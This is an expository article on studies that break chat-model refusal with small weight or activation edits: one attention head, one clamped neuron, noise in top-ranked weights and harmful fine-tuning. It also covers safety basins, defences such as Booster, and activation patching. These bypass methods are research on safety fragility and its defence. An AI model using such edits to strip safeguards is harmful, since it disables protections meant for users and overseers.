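# What the Smallest Safety-Breaking Weight Edits Reveal About How a Language Model Refuses

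## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A chat model is a large language model trained further to answer requests in conversation. Part of this training teaches it to decline some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. Like everything else the model does, refusal depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numerical parameters. From 2024 onwards, several research groups found that changing a very small share of these weights can make a chat model stop refusing. The results show that refusal is fragile. The results may also show how refusal works inside the model, but that depends on what we take a successful edit to prove.

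In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) altered the weights of one of the roughly one thousand attention heads in Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. A head contains about 400,000 of the model's seven billion parameters, or 0.006%, whereas earlier studies had changed about 5%. When the researchers chose the head separately for each harmful request, the share of requests that the model answered rose from 4% to 64%. The share reached 72% when they chose a single head for a whole collection of requests.

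It is tempting to conclude that the altered weights were the refusal mechanism. Zhou and colleagues come close to saying so. They write that they "prove the existence of safety-specific attention heads", and they define a model's safety parameters as the ones whose removal most reduces the probability of a refusal. Under that definition any weight that refusal happens to need counts as a safety weight, whatever else it does, so the definition settles in advance much of what one would want an experiment to settle. (They also report that these heads matter little for the model's helpfulness, which is evidence of a better kind.)

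### From tokens to a reply

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It produces a reply by choosing one token, appending it to the text and repeating the process. In a chat model, a template adds marker tokens around each request to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

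Each token starts out as a list of numbers, a vector, and passes through a stack of layers. Alpaca-7B, the model that Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used for their experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds something to it, first from its attention part and then from a feed-forward block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the stream $x$ for the token at position $i$ changes in layer $l$ as follows:

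$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention part of each layer consists of heads, 32 per layer in Alpaca-7B, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP processes each position separately. Its hidden units, called MLP neurons, each add a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly they respond. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

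This design has no built-in component for refusing. A refusal is a whole reply, and it typically begins when tokens such as "I" and "cannot" become likely right after the request. All the components write into one shared stream, so an early change affects the logits through every later component that reads the stream. This makes it hard to tell from the output alone where a behaviour came from.

A model's weights stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the values it computes from those weights for a particular input. A weight edit therefore affects every later input, whereas an intervention on activations lasts for one run. Some of the most striking results involve only activations. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, held one MLP neuron at a fixed value in each of seven models, which ranged from 1.7 to 70 billion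 parameters, without changing any weights. On average, the models then complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests in a test set of 100. Arditi and colleagues show that one intervention on activations, erasing a single "refusal direction", is mathematically equivalent to a certain weight edit. Such an equivalence is not guaranteed in general, so a result about one neuron's activation does not establish how small a weight edit could have the same effect.

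Most weights sit in matrices, which act on vectors by multiplication. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. A rank-one edit adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product of one column vector $b$ and one row vector $a^\top$, so that an input $o$ now yields

$$(W + b\,a^\top)\,o = W o + (a \cdot o)\,b$$

The edit adds $b$ to the output, scaled by how far the input points along $a$. Specifying such an edit to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes only 8,192 numbers, though the edit may change all 16.8 million entries.

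### How training teaches a model to refuse

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide the making of a chat model into three stages: pre-training on a large body of text, fine-tuning on instructions, and safety fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training of the existing weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the supervised form of safety fine-tuning, each harmful request comes with a preferred response $y^+$, usually a refusal, and training lowers the loss on that response, which is to say that it makes the response more probable. Preference training adds a rejected response $y^-$. In the common method of direct preference optimization, let $g(y)$ be the amount by which the loss on $y$ has fallen since the start of this stage. Training then maximizes the average of

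$$\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y^+) - \gamma\, g(y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants. The objective rewards the weights for moving toward the refusal and away from the compliant answer. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a practical case. The developers had their own model write the preferred refusals, because refusals written by people were so unlike its normal output that training on them made it refuse too much and forget other things.

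The amount of safety data is modest. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of models with an open training recipe, lists about 90,000 safety prompts among the 2.27 million used in supervised training of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, or 4%. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of that model on harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. The base model, before any fine-tuning, gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, the version after supervised training to 8.9%, and the finished model to 7.6%. In the sister model tuned for ordinary instructions, supervised training lowered the figure to 3.0%, and later stages left it slightly higher, at 3.9%. Most of the drop therefore came from supervised training, in which the model learns by imitating examples. The base model did not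 necessarily refuse the other 61% of requests, since a base model can fail to help without refusing.

Safety training may also change the weights only slightly. In a synthetic task and in Llama models, Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning changes MLP weights very little, and that the change mainly affects how the model processes unsafe inputs. If a small change added refusal, it is less surprising that a small change might remove it, though the two changes need not involve the same weights. In four models with public base versions, Kazemi and colleagues found that the neurons they studied already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts before safety training. This suggests that training connected refusal to an existing signal, so an edit could succeed by disrupting the signal, the connection or a later step.

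Refusal can also take different forms in different models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the same base models to refuse. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of attacks from the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with plain imitation, to 6.7% with imitation of written-out reasoning about safety, and to 1.2% with preference pairs. After plain imitation, an attention head had the largest measured effect on refusal. After training on reasoning, an MLP block did, and preference training spread the effect over many MLP blocks. The preference run used somewhat different prompts, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but it is reason to be wary of assuming that all language models share one refusal mechanism. Developers have also begun to train for something other than refusal. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*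 (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, whereas older models mostly either refused or complied.

### From a successful edit to a claim about the mechanism

Wang and Veitch describe an argument common in research on locating behaviours in language models. Researchers use a heuristic to guess a site, such as a layer, head, neuron or direction, and record its activations on a set of inputs. They then edit the site and generate new replies. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count this as evidence for localization, the claim that the site carries out or stores the behaviour. Studies of weight edits follow the same pattern, but the edit is lasting rather than temporary.

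Recording a model's activations supports different conclusions from editing the model, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains for refusal. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, an observer can read refusal off that layer, but the layer need not compute it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel from human vision, where information about an object's category is present across much of the visual system but only some of it predicts how people categorize. If intervening at a layer changes how often the model refuses, that establishes an effect under the tested conditions, but not that this is the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of attack.

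Papers often blur this distinction. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allows. That figure is uncertain because they assigned a causal strength to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely. Wang and Veitch go further, arguing that a successful edit is little or no evidence for localization. In their experiment on truthfulness, optimized edits at randomly chosen heads often did as well as edits at the heads they had located.

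If a small weight edit stops a language model from refusing, the edited weights did not necessarily produce the refusals. Cutting a wire can silence a radio even if the wire only supplied power or fed the loudspeaker. A radio doesn't adjust to a cut wire, but Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which later parts of a language model partly made up for a missing attention head. A weight edit can also add a new signal that pushes the model toward compliance while whatever produced the refusals keeps working.

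### Five claims of rising strength

The sentence "refusal happens here" can mean at least five things: that the site can control refusal, that refusal depends on it, that it can produce refusal by itself, that it stores what the model learnt about refusing, or that researchers know what computation it performs.

Control means only that some change at the site changes the behaviour. As Wang and Veitch remark, a successful edit establishes this trivially. The claim still has one testable implication, that the edit will also work on requests not used to find it. Kazemi and colleagues met this test by choosing their neurons with one set of prompts and measuring success on another.

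Refusal depends on a site if the unedited model refuses because of what that site contributes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the criterion in its simplest form, that removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. The test is ablation, which replaces a site's contribution with zero, its average or its value on another input. If refusal depends on the site, these versions of the test should roughly agree, and the effect should extend to many sorts of harmful request. The model should also stay otherwise competent, because a model too damaged to write a sentence would stop refusing whether or not refusal depended on the site. Kazemi and colleagues held a neuron at an abnormal value, which is not quite the same test because it adds an abnormal signal as well as removing the normal one.

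Ablating one site can exaggerate its importance or, where a backup exists, hide it. Hu and colleagues give examples from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch, the bird stops singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing has a larger effect because it also disrupts circuits downstream. In mice preparing a movement, the preparatory activity recovers after researchers briefly silence one side of a region of motor cortex, but not after they silence both sides.

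If a site can produce refusal alone, then refusal should occur when only that site is active. Researchers approximate this test with activation patching, in which they copy the site's activation from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one. If the site is sufficient, the model should then refuse the harmless request. Similarly, putting the site's original weights back into a model that has lost refusal should restore it. Kazemi and colleagues call one neuron sufficient to *bypass* safety, which means that it can control refusal, but not necessarily that it can produce one. Arditi and colleagues have better grounds for calling their direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", since removing it made models comply with harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. However, the rest of the model was intact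 and had to turn the added signal into a refusal. Neither sufficiency nor dependence implies the other, because a sufficient site may have a working duplicate, and a site that refusal depends on may be only one of several it requires.

If refusal is stored at a site, safety training should have changed the weights there. Undoing that change should remove refusal, and undoing a comparable change elsewhere should not. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Wang and Veitch describe a strict sense of localization in which a site must be unique or at least necessary, and they note that monitoring a behaviour by watching a few heads would require localization in this sense. The neurons that Kazemi and colleagues identified don't meet this standard, because their paper shows that suppressing any one of several was enough to remove refusal.

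Knowing what a component computes takes the most evidence, because different explanations can predict the same result for every edit tried so far. Suppose that ablating a certain head ends refusal. The head might detect that a request is harmful, carry that information from elsewhere to the position where the reply begins, or merely make apologetic wording more likely. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to work out from each explanation which later quantities should change, where and when, and which should stay the same. If the head is the model's only detector of harm, later layers should no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after the ablation. If it only makes apologetic wording more likely, later layers should still distinguish them, and the model might still decline in other words.

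## What makes one weight edit smaller than another

Zhou and colleagues' edit to one attention head was small because it changed few weights, whereas a rank-one edit is small because few numbers are needed to specify it. Size can also be measured by how far the weights move in total. The smallest edit by one measure is often not the smallest by another, and the two may be in different parts of the model. Inferring how refusal works from the location of a minimal edit therefore requires knowing which measure was used.

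### The minimal edit as an optimization problem

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\Delta$ for the change to them. A minimal edit solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathrm{size}(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(\theta+\Delta) \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad E(\theta+\Delta) \le E(\theta) + \tau$$

Here $r$ is a score that is positive when the model refuses a given harmful request, and $E$ is the error rate on other inputs, which may rise by at most a tolerance $\tau$. The second condition rules out edits that stop the refusals by damaging the model overall. The researcher chooses the measure of size, the score and the other inputs, and each choice affects which edit is smallest.

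To make models safer, Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, look for the smallest change to a layer's weights, measured by the sum of squares, that keeps the layer's output at least a set distance from the representations of forbidden words. For a single forbidden word, the solution is a rank-one edit with a closed form. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 11% to zero for Llama-3.1 8B and from 30% to 5.9% for Mistral 7B. However, only 26.7% of the edited Mistral's replies contained a refusal. They judged attack success only by whether a particular word or sentence appeared, and the constraint also concerned forbidden words, so an edit could meet the constraint and lower the measured success rate without making the model refuse.

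### A smallest edit worked by hand

In a linear model one can find the smallest edit exactly. Suppose that a weight matrix $W$ receives an input vector $x$, that a fixed vector $u$ converts the output into a score $s = u^\top W x$, and that the model refuses when $s$ is positive. An edit $\Delta$ cancels the score if

$$u^\top (W+\Delta)\, x = 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \sum_{i,j} u_i x_j \Delta_{ij} = -s$$

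Let $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the usual measure of distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum on the right cannot exceed $\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$ in absolute value. So $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ must be at least $|s| / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert)$, and it reaches this minimum only if $\Delta$ is a multiple of $u x^\top$. The smallest edit is therefore

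$$\Delta^{*} = -\,\frac{s\; u\, x^\top}{\lVert u\rVert^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

This edit has rank one and follows the gradient, because the gradient of $s$ with respect to $W$ is $u x^\top$. In a deep network, the gradient describes the score accurately only for small changes, so the same calculation gives an estimate.

Take $u = (3, 4)$, $x = (1, 2)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u\,x^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

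Then $Wx = (2, 1)$ and $s = 3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 1 = 10$. The second matrix holds the slope of the score with respect to each weight, so raising the bottom-right weight by 1 raises the score by 8. Each edit below brings the score to exactly zero.

| What counts as size | Smallest edit | Weights changed | Total norm | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights changed | −1.25 to the bottom-right weight | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
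| Total norm (least squares) | −0.24 and −0.48 in the top row, −0.32 and −0.64 in the bottom row | 4 | 0.894 | 0.64 |
| Largest single change | −0.476 to every weight | 4 | 0.952 | 0.476 |

Changing any one of the four weights could cancel the score. The bottom-right weight has the steepest slope, so it needs the least change, 10/8. To keep the largest change as low as possible, every weight has to move by the same amount, 10/21, where 21 is the sum of the slopes. Each edit is the smallest by its own measure, so two researchers could reach different conclusions about the same matrix only because they chose different measures. One who counted weights would report that a single weight controls the score, while one who used the norm would report an effect spread over the whole matrix.

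The least-squares edit also affects other inputs. For an input $z$, it changes the score by $-s\,(x \cdot z)/\lVert x\rVert^2$. An input at right angles to $x$, such as $(2, -1)$, keeps its score, but that of $(1, 1)$ falls by 6. If the score of $(1, 1)$ has to stay the same, the smallest edit becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -1.2 \\ 1.6 & -1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its norm is 2.83, more than three times that of the unrestricted edit, and half its entries now have the opposite sign. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room to change one input's score without disturbing another's. But a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject may have similar vectors, and separating them could take a much larger edit than changing both. (ROME, a method for rewriting single facts in a model, makes this concern part of its measure of size, which is how much the edit disturbs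 a layer's output on ordinary text.)

### Rescaling can move the smallest edit

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, the product of the weights is 10. The smallest edit that brings this product to zero changes $a$ by 2, since the alternative is to change $b$ by 5. With $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, the model computes the same function, but the smallest edit now changes $b$ by 1, so its site has moved from the first layer to the second.

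Large networks have the same property. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) points out that multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 does not change the output of a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) concludes more generally that ordinary distance between weights partly reflects how the network is written down, and only partly the function it computes.

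The usual remedy is to measure relative size by dividing the norm of each layer's change by the norm of that layer's weights. In the example, cancelling the product through $a$ or through $b$ then changes that weight by 100% in either version. The relative measure doesn't depend on the scaling, and it gives both sites the same edit size because the original difference between them came only from the scaling.

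Dividing an edit's size by the layer's norm corrects only for the rescaling of whole layers. Suppose a layer has two weights, $(2, 2)$, each feeding its own weight in the next layer. Removing the first is an edit of 71% of the layer's norm. If we multiply that weight by 10 and divide the one it feeds by 10 to compensate, the layer becomes $(20, 2)$, and removing the first weight is an edit of 99.5%. Normalizing each neuron separately corrects for this. Attention heads allow changes beyond rescaling. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that any invertible linear transformation can be applied to the values a head computes and undone in the matrix that writes the head's output, and that the queries and keys allow a similar change. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes the result as a large redundancy, in which many different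 parameter settings produce identical behaviour.

Some descriptions of an edit change less under these transformations than others. An edit to a single entry of a head's value matrix can become an edit to a whole row when the head's internal coordinates change. But a rank-one edit stays rank-one, and an edit confined to one head stays in that head. A neuron in an ordinary MLP also remains the same unit, apart from its scale and its index in the layer. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether refusal depends on a particular head or neuron than whether it depends on an individual weight in an attention matrix.

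### Worst-case and random perturbations

Instead of looking for the smallest edit with a given effect, researchers can fix a size and look for the edit with the greatest effect. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* introduced this idea into the training of image classifiers. At that time, the best defence against adversarial examples (images with small, deliberate alterations that cause misclassification) was to train on such images. The defence worked much better on training images than on new ones. One network reached 84% accuracy on altered training images but only 43% on altered test images. The gap tended to be smaller where the loss changed little when the weights moved, so the researchers trained the network to withstand harmful changes to its weights as well:

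$$\min_{w}\ \max_{v}\ \rho(w+v) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert v_l\rVert \le \gamma\,\lVert w_l\rVert \ \text{ for every layer } l$$

where $\rho$ is the loss on altered images and $v$ is the worst-case weight change. In one comparison, this raised accuracy on altered test images from 52.8% to 55.4%. The benefit has limits. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that training against larger weight changes made a network less robust to altered images, so resistance to changes in the weights is not the same property as resistance to hostile inputs.

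In the 2020 experiments, a worst-case change of 0.5% of each layer's norm raised the loss sharply. Random changes had no obvious effect until they were about as large as the weights, or about 200 times the size of that worst-case change.

A gap like this between random and chosen edits should appear in any large model, even one with no special weak spot. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For a model with seven billion weights that is about 1 in 84,000, so if the score responded linearly, a random edit would have to be about 84,000 times as long as the best one to have the same effect. The measured gap was smaller, perhaps because networks aren't linear and a random change as large as the weights does damage in other ways.

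*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this contrast in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with about seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers moved each model's weights in a random direction and in a worst-case direction of the same norm. Moving a considerable distance in the random direction barely changed scores in safety, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. In the worst-case direction, every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. They chose that direction to do the most damage, without requiring the model to stay competent, so the collapse reveals little about refusal in particular.

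Developers of safety training now use simulated worst-case changes as a defence. Companies that let customers fine-tune a model have to protect it before they see the customers' data, which may contain harmful examples. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested a method called Booster, which simulates a harmful update during safety training:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta - \epsilon\,\frac{g_h}{\lVert g_h\rVert}, \qquad g_{\text{final}} = g_s + \lambda\,(g_h - \tilde g_h)$$

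Here $g_h$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and $\tilde g_h$ is the same gradient after a step of length $\epsilon$ that makes those answers more likely. Their difference is large where a small harmful update would quickly lower the loss on harmful answers. Adding this difference to $g_s$, the gradient on the safety data, moves the model towards weights where such an update lowers that loss less. A related method, Vaccine, applies a worst-case shift to activations instead of weights.

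Akram and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training with Booster, with Vaccine and with both combined, and then fine-tuned all three versions on harmful examples. Before this fine-tuning, each version refused all ten test prompts. Afterwards, the Booster version refused five, the Vaccine version three and the combined version two. The combined version refused four in a repeat run, so the ranking means little with only ten prompts. The experiment also had no undefended model for comparison, so it does not show how much any of the methods helped.

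### Noise in a small share of the weights

In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked a model's weights by their estimated importance for safety. They added random noise to the top 0.1% to 5% and compared the effect with that of adding noise to an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

Any ranking of this kind depends on an assumption about how much each weight will change. To a first approximation, changing a weight changes the safety score by the slope for that weight times the size of the change. Ranking weights by slope alone assumes they all change by the same amount. Another common method multiplies the slope by the weight's value, which assumes each weight changes in proportion to its value. In the two-by-two example above, the first method ranks the bottom-right weight first, because its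 slope is 8, and the second ranks it last, because its value is zero. Qi and colleagues instead multiply the slope by the standard deviation of the weights to estimate how much each is likely to change.

They chose the weights with prompts from one benchmark and tested the models on others. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that each model fully complied with, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

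| Model | No noise | Top 0.1% | Top 1% | Top 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-it | 15.3 | 42.4 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 16.5 |
| Llama3-70B-it | 16.2 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 67.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-base | 55.1 | 73.5 | 78.5 | 81.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-it | 13.0 | 26.3 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-it | 19.5 | 36.6 | 45.9 | 56.0 | 20.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-it | 20.1 | 53.5 | 66.8 | 75.1 | 22.8 |
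| Qwen3-30B-A3B-it | 3.2 | 17.6 | 24.2 | 36.2 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-it | 9.1 | 27.6 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 9.9 |

In every model, adding noise to the top 0.1% of weights increased compliance with harmful requests far more than adding noise to 50 times as many random weights. Garbled output cannot explain the increase, because only full compliance counted as a success. The ranking also helped identify weights that ordinary training could change with little effect on safety. Fine-tuning only the lowest-ranked 10% of Llama3-8B's weights to classify news stories raised compliance with harmful requests from 15.0% to 15.8%, while fine-tuning a random 10% raised it to 25.4%.

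The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal, but the reason is less clear. Random noise is as likely to raise a weight as to lower it. If the score responded linearly, as the ranking assumes, noise should make a model safer about as often as it makes it less safe. Compliance in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B could have moved substantially in either direction, but it rose by 23 points with noise in the top 1% of weights. Perhaps the noise disrupts a delicate computation that refusals depend on. In that case, the slopes identified sensitive weights but did not describe the effect of changing them. Weights other than the top-ranked ones also have an effect. For Llama3-8B-it, noise in the top 1% according to an older ranking raised compliance to 37.6%.

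The percentages in the table are also based on the number of weights changed. An edit to 0.1% of a model's weights can have a large or small total norm, depending on how much each weight changes. The study shows that a sparse edit can be enough to break safety, which doesn't imply that an edit with a small norm can be.

### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's safety changes as all its weights move away from their trained values. They randomly changed the weights of four open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters, scaling the change in each layer to the norm of that layer's weights. At each step they ran 80 harmful prompts and searched the replies for typical refusal wording. The models stayed as safe as before within a region around the original weights, which the paper calls a "safety basin", and lost their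 safety almost at once beyond it. A keyword search would count nonsense as compliance, but they report that the models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing.

The edge of a basin can be abrupt even if nothing inside the model changes abruptly. In the worked example, the score falls steadily from 10 to 0 as the edit grows, but the model keeps refusing until the score reaches 0. Any behaviour that depends on a threshold would look like this. Peng and colleagues think the basin shape is specific to safety, because the models' performance on general knowledge declined gradually. But Chen and colleagues also found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge when they graded the models' written answers as right or wrong. The landscape was smooth when they instead measured the probabilities that the models gave to answers. They do not think thresholds are the full explanation,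 because the wording of an answer often changed inside the basin while its content stayed correct.

The size of the basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Peng and colleagues summarize a basin with the VISAGE score, which is 100 minus the average attack success rate over random changes of up to half the weights' norm. For one version of Mistral-7B, removing the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) lowered the score from 74.1 to 20.8.

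Peng and colleagues propose VISAGE as a measure of how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning, but the evidence for this is thin. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, but after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, they complied with 85.2% and 89.2% of harmful requests. The higher-scoring model complied less often, as predicted, but there are only two models, and both had lost nearly all their safety. This is not surprising, because fine-tuning does not move a model in a random direction, and random directions rarely come close to the gradient.

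Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning directions at equal distances. Further training of Qwen2.5-7B by its developers moved it in a direction about as harmless as a random one. Training on a general set of instructions narrowed the basin. Training on harmful examples made safety collapse quickly but left the model's other abilities intact, which makes this direction much closer to a minimal edit, as defined above, than the worst-case direction is.

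They also proved a bound on how much damage any edit of a given length can do. Let $p$ be a model's average safety score when random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is present in every weight. After an edit $\Delta$,

$$p_{\text{after}} \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{before}}) - \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established a score of at least 0.9 at $\sigma = 0.003$. The guarantee then falls to 0.5 at an edit of norm 0.0038, so changing a single weight by 0.004 is enough to exceed it. The random noise itself has a norm of about 250. The theorem holds for every direction, but the distance it covers is some 65,000 times shorter than the random changes that the model tolerates. The bound also uses absolute distance, so rescaling the layers would change it without changing what the model does. Enlarging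 the basin may still be useful in practice. When Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with noise in its weights, it lost less of its earlier ability in later fine-tuning.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtracted an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned counterpart to find the direction in which safety training had moved them, which they called the alignment direction. The aligned model stayed safe when its weights were moved a long way along this direction, but quickly became unsafe when they were moved in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They therefore describe the basin as narrow, and the directions perpendicular to the alignment direction as the dangerous ones.

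Describing harmful fine-tuning as movement at right angles to the alignment direction is too broad, because in a space with so many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one, including random directions that do no harm. The measured cosine with the alignment direction was close to zero for both harmful fine-tuning (0.0006) and random directions (0.0085). The paper's defence, which penalises all movement at right angles to the alignment direction, still reduced unsafe outputs from 21.5% to 4.1%, averaged over training sets with up to 20% harmful data. Some of this reduction may come from keeping the weights near their starting point, although a rival method that limits drift only reached 14.5%.

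By definition, subtracting the whole alignment direction turns the aligned model back into the unaligned one. Harmful fine-tuning removes refusal by moving the weights a much shorter distance in a different direction. The shortest edit that removes refusal therefore does not reverse the training that produced refusal, and the weights it changes need not be where that training stored anything.

### Why distance does not identify a mechanism

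The length of the smallest edit is a good measure of fragility. It indicates how much deliberate change a behaviour can survive, which matters to a developer who releases a model's weights or sells fine-tuning. It is a poor guide to how the model produces the behaviour, and the worked example shows why. Compare the original matrix with another:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 10/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

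$W$ and $W'$ both give a score of 10 on the same input. In $W$, the top-right weight contributes 6 and the bottom-left weight 4. In $W'$, the top-left weight contributes all 10. All three smallest edits in the first table are still the same for both matrices, because they depend only on $s$, $u$ and $x$. The one-weight edit changes the bottom-right weight, which is zero in both matrices and so contributes nothing to either score. This edit adds −10 to the score, which cancels the 10 that the other weights still contribute.

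That weight was already zero, so ablating it by setting it to zero would have had no effect. The search for a minimal edit gives the opposite result for the same weight because it measures how strongly the score would respond if the weight changed, whereas ablation measures what the weight contributes.

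## Choosing where to edit with gradients and attribution patching

Measuring what one part of a model contributes to refusal takes at least one extra run of the model, and a large model has too many parts to test them all. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate which parts matter, then test only those. The search for a minimal edit usually uses gradients too, so when both methods identify the same head or layer, much of the agreement may come from the shared gradient rather than from independent evidence.

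### Activation patching

Activation patching directly measures how a site in the model, such as the output of one MLP, affects the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one site with the value saved from the Louvre run and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the overwritten activation carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every other site of interest.

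Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, so it reveals nothing about what they have in common. Zero ablation is less selective because it removes everything an activation carries, including the information that the text is in English or concerns a place.

For refusal, a suitable pair might be "How do I get rid of a witness?" and "How do I get rid of a stain?" Let $s$ be a refusal score, such as the logit of a word that typically opens a refusal minus the logit of a word that opens a helpful answer. If a site has activation $a$ on the harmful request and $a'$ on the harmless one, its effect is

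$$I = s(\text{harmful request, with } a \text{ replaced by } a') - s(\text{harmful request})$$

A large negative value means that this refusal depended on the site, but the site may not recognize harm. A head that only distinguishes people from household objects would also show an effect, so the researcher needs several pairs that differ in other ways.

Copying an activation from the harmless run into the harmful run tests whether refusal depends on a site, while copying in the other direction tests whether the site is enough to produce refusal. Suppose a model refuses only when two heads are both active. Replacing either head's activation in the harmful run then ends the refusal, but activating one head in the harmless run does nothing. If either head alone is enough, replacing one in the harmful run does nothing, but activating one in the harmless run produces a refusal. Heimersheim and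 Nanda point out that both arrangements occur in real models. In experiments they cite, backup heads made up for about 70% of the effect lost when the main head failed, so patching the main head would show only about 30% of its usual contribution.

Each patch takes one forward pass, a run of the model from input to logits. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Testing every one would take that many forward passes for a single pair of prompts.

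### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate:

$$I \approx \nabla_a s \cdot (a' - a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a s$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in the activation. Multiplying each rate by the difference in that number between the two runs and adding up the products gives the estimated effect. The estimate is exact only if the score changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$.

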